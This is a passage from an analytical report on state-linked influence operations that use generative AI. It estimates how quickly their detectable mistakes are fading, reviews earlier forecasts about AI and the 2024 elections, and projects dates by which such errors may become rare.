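The commercial teams may start with an advantage because they already have ordinary marketing skills, which a police officer assigned to the same job would have to learn. The firm that OpenAI thinks runs Stop News also produced advertisements for unlicensed online gambling, and it had ChatGPT write video descriptions and hashtags designed to rank well in searches.

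### Have operators learned, or have the tools improved?

Ten improvements in the public record are specific enough to sort by cause. Three needed no better model:

- No Bell's and other operators' efforts to get rid of long dashes before ChatGPT reliably obeyed
- Dark Clark's use of real researchers
- the corrected byline at the Burke Institute

Three of the seven changes came mostly from better or cheaper models: the improved English of Bogus Bylines, the matching photos and videos of ANO Dialog's invented Armenians, and the extra languages on X. The other four could have come from the models or from operators learning: the end of posts containing AI refusals, the cut in Stop News's images, the corrected Japanese hashtag, and the overnight pauses of pro-Russian accounts.

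By that count, operator learning explains between three and seven of the ten. But the count gives a changed byline the same weight as fluent English, which matters far more. If the ten are weighted by importance, better tools probably account for well over half of the improvement.

A good deal of evidence supports the rival view that operators have learned next to nothing and only the tools have changed. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy found more speed and scale in late 2025 but not more sophistication. Dark Clark's central idea was to hire real writers who don't know their employer, which people linked to the Internet Research Agency had already done for PeaceData in 2020. OpenAI compared both of its October 2026 cases with operations from before AI. Language errors have mostly survived where the chatbot had no chance to remove them. Of six operations from 2025 and 2026 with such errors, at least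 four involved faulty text that had bypassed the chatbot or that somebody had altered afterwards.

Operators have learned some things themselves. A person decided to remove the long dashes from a finished article, and No Bell's manager sent detailed feedback without being prompted by a model. But there is perhaps a 70% chance that what operators learned was minor and that most of the improvement came from the models. The main doubt is about operations nobody has found.

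### Estimates for each kind of mistake

The ranges below show how long the share of operations making each mistake took to halve during 2023–26. "Medium" confidence means there is about a two-in-three chance that the true figure lies in the range, and "low" means about one in two.

| Kind of mistake | Time for the share to halve | Main source of the change | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool leftovers | 6 months to 3 years | Unclear; possibly models that refuse in less recognisable words | Low |
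| AI-looking style | 6 months to just over 2 years | Better models, plus some learning about long dashes | Medium |
| Language errors | 2 to 5 years | Better models, for text that operators give them | Low |
| Account behaviour | 3 years or longer | Operator learning, and removals by platforms | Medium |
| Security lapses | 3 years or longer, if the share fell at all | Nothing visible | Low |

Only the range for style comes directly from the coded cases. The table shows no fall in language errors, but the sample is small, and it counts an operation with one odd caption the same as one that cannot write a correct sentence. A count of errors per thousand words would almost certainly have fallen faster. The range for account behaviour relies partly on Two Six's evidence that accounts are now active at more human-like hours. The coded cases alone would suggest almost no progress.

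## When will detectable sloppiness disappear?

Researchers have been forecasting better influence operations since before ChatGPT came out, and much of what they expected has arrived late or not at all. Halving times are easy to turn into dates, but the record of those earlier forecasts shows which parts of such a prediction to distrust.

### What researchers expected in January 2023

*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023), which Graphika checked in 2025, lists seven changes that language models might bring. It drew on a workshop of 30 experts in October 2021, a year before ChatGPT. The researchers gave no dates and said that their projections of technical progress were "not intended as explicit forecasts", so a prediction can only have failed in the loose sense that it hasn't come true in nearly four years.

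| What might change | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| More, and more varied, propagandists | Unclear; Russia, China and Iran still dominate the public record |
| Hired firms matter more | Held, though their use was growing before chatbots |
| Campaigns get bigger | Held for websites such as CopyCop's, but known accounts on X post half as often as in 2024 |
| Existing methods get cheaper | Held |
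| New tactics appear, such as one-to-one chatbots | Partly; one business had Claude decide when its personas should comment |
| Messages become more credible | Partly; AI-assisted articles got past editors, but those on DCWeekly were no more persuasive than its earlier ones |
| Propaganda becomes harder to discover | Not in the cases on record, and unknown for the rest |

The predictions about cost and volume were the most accurate. The last prediction was reasonable when the researchers made it, because investigators often found campaigns by noticing that many accounts posted the same text, and a language model can word every post differently. But some operators still post identical text, and the researchers did not predict that AI companies would read operators' prompts and publish what they found.

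Goldstein and colleagues also expected models to spare operators some risky shortcuts. Their example was the Inside Syria Media Center, a front for Russian military intelligence whose invented journalists plagiarised one another until an editor noticed. The freelancers hired for PeaceData also became suspicious. A model that writes a long article in seconds should have made both copying and hiring writers unnecessary. Yet in 2026 the Burke Institute's site was full of copied articles, and Dark Clark, the most successful operation OpenAI has exposed, hired real researchers.

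The paper's arithmetic helps explain why mistakes survive. Suppose a person can write L_h posts an hour or check L_r, and a share p of the model's posts is usable. If running the model costs almost nothing, using it is cheaper than writing by hand whenever L_r/L_h > 1/p. At p = 20%, the operator has to check more than five posts in the time it takes to write one, which most people can do.

That calculation assumes that somebody reads every post. An operator who reads 100 posts an hour will catch 80 bad ones if only 20% are usable, but just one if 99% are. Better models therefore make mistakes rarer but also weaken the reason to check for them, so a few absurd posts may keep getting through for a long time.

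### The 2024 elections

The warnings before 2024 were more specific. In an essay in Fortune (2023), the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that cheap propaganda would let more countries join Russia, China and Iran. He also wrote that propaganda was harder to distribute than to write, a point that many later warnings left out. According to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026), people expected the US presidential vote to be the "first AI election", with floods of deepfakes and fabricated evidence of fraud.

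Carr and Köhler, writing for the Munich Security Conference, describe calls in a cloned Joe Biden voice that may have gone to up to 25,000 New Hampshire voters. They also describe Chinese deepfakes before Taiwan's election, which Microsoft called its first confirmed case of a state using AI material to influence a foreign vote. Both were exposed quickly. Axios' *OpenAI report details election interference efforts, hoaxes* (2024), published a month before the US vote, quotes OpenAI's view that threat actors "look like they're still experimenting".

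Meta concluded after the 2024 elections that generative AI's impact had been modest. Clegg (2024), in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections*, reported that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of all fact-checked misinformation during the major campaigns. The company removed about 20 new covert operations that year and found that such networks had made only "incremental" gains from generative AI. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy cite a similar figure from Anthropic, which estimated that election-related activity made up under 0.5% of all use of its models, rising to just over 1% shortly before the US vote.

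These figures don't measure how well operators hid. Fact-checkers rate what somebody flags, and a fluent AI-written comment gives nobody a reason to flag it. Meta also sells AI, so it has an interest in a reassuring answer. But observers with less at stake saw much the same thing. Brookings, which collected examples of AI in campaigns, reported a general consensus that AI use in the general election was not widespread, though it stressed that it had seen only glimpses.

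Linzer and Harper (2025) warned in *Countdown to the Midterms* against mistaking this for stability. Three weeks before the 2026 midterms, Drozdiak (2026) reported in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* that officials feared operators would use their AI tools to target the election, though it wasn't clear that they were doing so. Storm-1516's fake accuser then appeared in Texas, with the same stiff lips and flat voice as earlier deepfakes.

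Forecasters in both years knew what the tools could do, but they were wrong mostly because they assumed that operators would use them well and find an audience.

### Forecasts with probabilities

RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will any of Meta's 2023 threat disruption reports indicate* asked whether Meta would report that year that an influence operation might have used a language model. The crowd's final forecast put the probability at 16%, and Meta reported no such case. But DCWeekly's operators were already using AI that autumn, so forecasts about documented cases depend partly on how long investigators take to document them.

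*INFER crowd and expert forecasts shape a talk for government officials* (Frick, 2023) compares forecasts from the same platform, then called INFER, with those of people attending a seminar for officials that summer. The platform's forecasters expected slower change on all six questions about AI and disinformation. For example, they gave digital provenance technology a 29% chance of a particular advance, while the seminar attendees gave it 42%.

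On Metaculus' *Will Meta claim that there was AI-driven "coordinated inauthentic behavior"* (2023), 64 forecasters gave a 66% chance that Meta would report such activity aimed at the 2024 US presidential election. Clegg said in his statement that covert networks used generative AI, but he didn't tie that use to the US vote, so whether this counts as a yes depends on how strictly one reads the question.

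Cautious forecasts did badly when the subject was AI itself. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews 38 resolved questions from a 2022 tournament and finds that participants underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters, who had excellent records on other subjects, underestimated it most. Together, these records suggest that whatever depends on the model will change quickly and whatever depends on the operator will change slowly.

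### Current forecasts

The most prominent current forecast is the paper on AI swarms that Schroeder and colleagues published in *Science* in January 2026. They expect personas to become harder to detect, and agents to run huge numbers of small experiments and spread whichever version works best. They hedge nearly every claim with "can" or "may", and the only timescale they give is "the next few years", which they describe as the time left to prepare.

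Such experiments would remove only some mistakes. An agent that optimises for engagement will drop a phrase that puts readers off, but it gains no clicks by fixing details that readers rarely check, such as a page's earlier names. Schroeder and colleagues also suggest that some actors may welcome exposure because it spreads confusion. Those actors would have little reason to fix their mistakes.

O'Neill (2026), in *Foreign Threats to U.S. Elections Are Maturing Faster Than the Defenses*, is unsure whether American election security can adapt as fast as foreign capabilities are growing. Operators could outpace those defenses while still making plenty of mistakes, so this doesn't tell us when the mistakes will disappear. Forecasting platforms don't seem to have a question about them. One of the nearest is on Metaculus, where forecasters give an 8% chance that a US court will block an election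 result in 2027–28 because of foreign interference.

### A target that somebody could check

"Sloppiness will disappear" is too vague to be wrong. A better target would be the first calendar year in which fewer than 10% of documented state-linked operations show tool leftovers, AI-looking style or language errors that a native reader would notice. Three rules make it usable:

- An operation counts in the year when somebody first describes it in public.
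- It fails if any published account describes at least one mistake of these three kinds.
- The year counts only if it has at least 30 operations.

The 23 operations coded earlier give a starting point, although they are sorted by when they were active. Of the 15 from 2023–25, 13 (87%) would have failed, compared with four of the eight (50%) from 2026. With only eight cases, the true rate for 2026 could be anywhere from about 16% to 84%.

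The test is harder for large operations to pass. If one post in 1,000 contains a mistake, an operation that publishes 1,000 posts has a 63% chance of making at least one. To get that chance below 10%, it would need an error rate of about one in 9,500. In practice, the test is a little easier because investigators don't read everything.

Selection bias makes the target even harder to reach. If investigators are six times likelier to catch an operation that makes these mistakes, the documented share will fall to 10% only when the true share is under 2%. The target will therefore be met only after most operations already look clean. Chance also affects the result, since a sample of 30 operations with a true failure rate of 10% would meet the target about 41% of the time.

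### From earlier tools to a date

No source gives the dates that follow. They are judgements, and each step could be wrong.

Visible flaws lasted about five years in generated faces, about six in stock video presenters, more than eight in deepfakes and more than 20 in bots. The median is at least seven years. If detectable sloppiness lasts that long after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, it would disappear in about 2030.

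Extrapolating the measured pace gives a similar date. If the odds of failing keep falling as they did between the two groups of operations, the failure rate reaches 10% in spring 2028. If the rate itself keeps falling by the same proportion each year, it reaches 10% in late 2030. Both dates are probably too early, because a single mistake of any kind is enough to fail, so the date depends on the kind that disappears most slowly. Language errors appeared in 38% of the 2026 cases. With a halving time of two to five years, they would drop below 10% between 2030 and 2036. Together, the three calculations move the estimate to about 2031.

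Better models should bring that forward, because much less text would bypass the model if an agent built the website, filled in the profiles and captioned the videos. Nobody has yet documented a state operation that works this way at scale, but forecasters have tended to underestimate the technology, so two years seems a fair allowance, which gives 2029.

Incentives tend to preserve detectable sloppiness. Many sponsors pay for volume, and some value having their operations exposed. The operators who benefit least from experience also keep being replaced by new ones.

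### Why newcomers keep the errors coming

Suppose that 30% of each year's operations are newcomers, and that 60% of newcomers make a visible mistake, compared with only 20% of experienced operators. The overall rate is 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 20% = 32%. Even if every team improves with experience, new ones arrive each year, so the overall rate stays at 32% as long as those three percentages don't change.

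Even if every veteran became perfect, the overall rate would still be 18%. Getting below the 10% target would also require newcomers to cut their own rate from 60% to under 33%. Because newcomers have no experience, that improvement would have to come from better tools or from staff who learned the trade elsewhere.

The inputs are invented, but the example shows how much the overall error rate depends on newcomers. If both groups' error rates halved every 1.9 years, roughly the pace in the coded cases, the overall rate would fall from 32% to 10% in just over three years. If the newcomers' rate halved every 3.8 years instead, that would take nearly five. If Schneier is right that cheap tools will attract more countries and contractors, beginners will run a larger share of operations. If half of all operations were new, the overall rate would be 40%.

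This adds almost two years to the estimate. Late discovery adds about another year, because an operation exposed in 2030 may have made its mistakes in 2028 or 2029. The final median estimate for meeting the target is 2032, with an 80% range from 2029 to after 2040. There is perhaps a 15% chance that the target will still be unmet at the end of 2040.

### Dates for each kind of mistake

A single date would hide large differences between teams, so the tables below divide them into three groups. "Careful units" are established teams with money, supervision and something to lose, such as Dark Clark's. The "typical operation" is a contractor or state unit working to a quota. The "careless tail" consists of beginners and cheap teams that publish without checking. Each cell gives the median year in which fewer than 10% of documented operations in that group will make the mistake, with the 80% range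 in brackets. "Now" means by the end of 2026.

For readers and outside researchers, who see only what operators publish:

| Kind of mistake | Careful units | Typical operation | Careless tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool leftovers | Now (now–2028) | 2027 (now–2030) | 2031 (2028–after 2040) |
| AI-looking style | Now (now–2029) | 2028 (now–2033) | 2033 (2029–after 2040) |
| Language errors | 2027 (now–2031) | 2031 (2028–2038) | 2036 (2030–after 2040) |
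| Account-behaviour errors | 2030 (2027–2038) | 2036 (2030–after 2040) | After 2040 (2033–after 2040) |

Investigators have reported no leftovers, AI-looking style or language errors in Dark Clark, Bogus Bylines or the Iranian Instagram network, so two cells in the table are already marked "now". The date for language errors is a little later because a large operation has many places where errors can appear. The Burke Institute campaign's Telegram profile was gibberish, for example, even though OpenAI considered the campaign unusually elaborate.

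The dates for style apply mainly to text and still pictures. Judging by deepfakes, flaws in video will probably take two or three years longer to disappear from a typical operation. Account-behaviour errors will disappear last because a better model can't give an invented expert a real career, and some fixes, such as ageing an account for two years, take time however good the software is.

For platforms and AI providers, which can also see logins, prompts and hidden marks:

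| Kind of mistake | Careful units | Typical operation | Careless tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden leftovers, such as invisible watermarks | 2029 (now–2037) | 2034 (2029–after 2040) | 2039 (2031–after 2040) |
| AI-looking style that software can detect | 2031 (2027–after 2040) | 2036 (2030–after 2040) | After 2040 (2033–after 2040) |
| Account-behaviour errors | 2037 (2030–after 2040) | After 2040 (2034–after 2040) | After 2040 (2037–after 2040) |
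| Security lapses | 2031 (2028–after 2040) | 2036 (2030–after 2040) | After 2040 (2033–after 2040) |

This table omits language errors because platforms read the same posts as everyone else, so the dates for readers apply to platforms too. The other table omits security lapses because readers seldom see them.

These dates are later mostly because platforms can compare accounts and recheck old material with newer detectors. Several medians fall after 2040, the last year the ranges cover, and mean little more than that no end is foreseeable.

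The dates for security lapses are the least reliable, because operators could move their paperwork to open-weight models at any time. The dates also depend on who is publishing. If OpenAI stopped reporting what it finds in prompts, documented security lapses would almost vanish, even if operators had learned nothing.

### What would move the dates

Some observations should bring the dates forward:

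- **A documented operation in which agents run everything a reader sees.** One case would suggest that language errors will end about a year sooner for typical operations, and several in the same year would be worth two or three.
- **Leaked contracts that penalise bad work.** If the next leak from a contractor shows a sponsor refusing to pay for articles with mistakes in them, the allowance for incentives is too large.
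- **Clean first attempts.** Newcomers matter most, so a run of new teams whose first known campaign has no visible mistakes would count for more than another polished effort from an experienced one.

Others should push them back:

- **Operations from countries that have not run them before.** With the error rates assumed above, every extra ten percentage points of newcomers adds four points to the overall rate.
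- **Old teams with old habits.** If Spamouflage is still typing Chinese punctuation into English posts in 2029, nine years after Graphika first reported on its English-language videos, experience is worth less than the forecast assumes.
- **A move to weaker models.** Operators who leave ChatGPT to avoid being watched may end up with a private model that writes worse Swahili or Armenian.

The documented error rate can also change because of the investigators. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, wants AI and social media companies to publish regular reports on foreign influence operations, including their scale, and the federal government to restore resources for tracking them. If that happened, the documented rate might fall, because better-funded investigators would catch more of the careful operations. If the companies stopped publishing, the rate would rise, because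 more of the cases would come from journalists and volunteers, who mostly find what anybody can see.

Checking the same kind of sample every year would help to separate the two. Native speakers could mark the errors in 50 randomly chosen posts from each operation, mixed with genuine posts on the same subjects, without knowing which were which. Their error counts would depend much less on what each investigator thought worth mentioning, and the genuine posts would show how often readers mistake ordinary bad writing for the work of a foreign operation.
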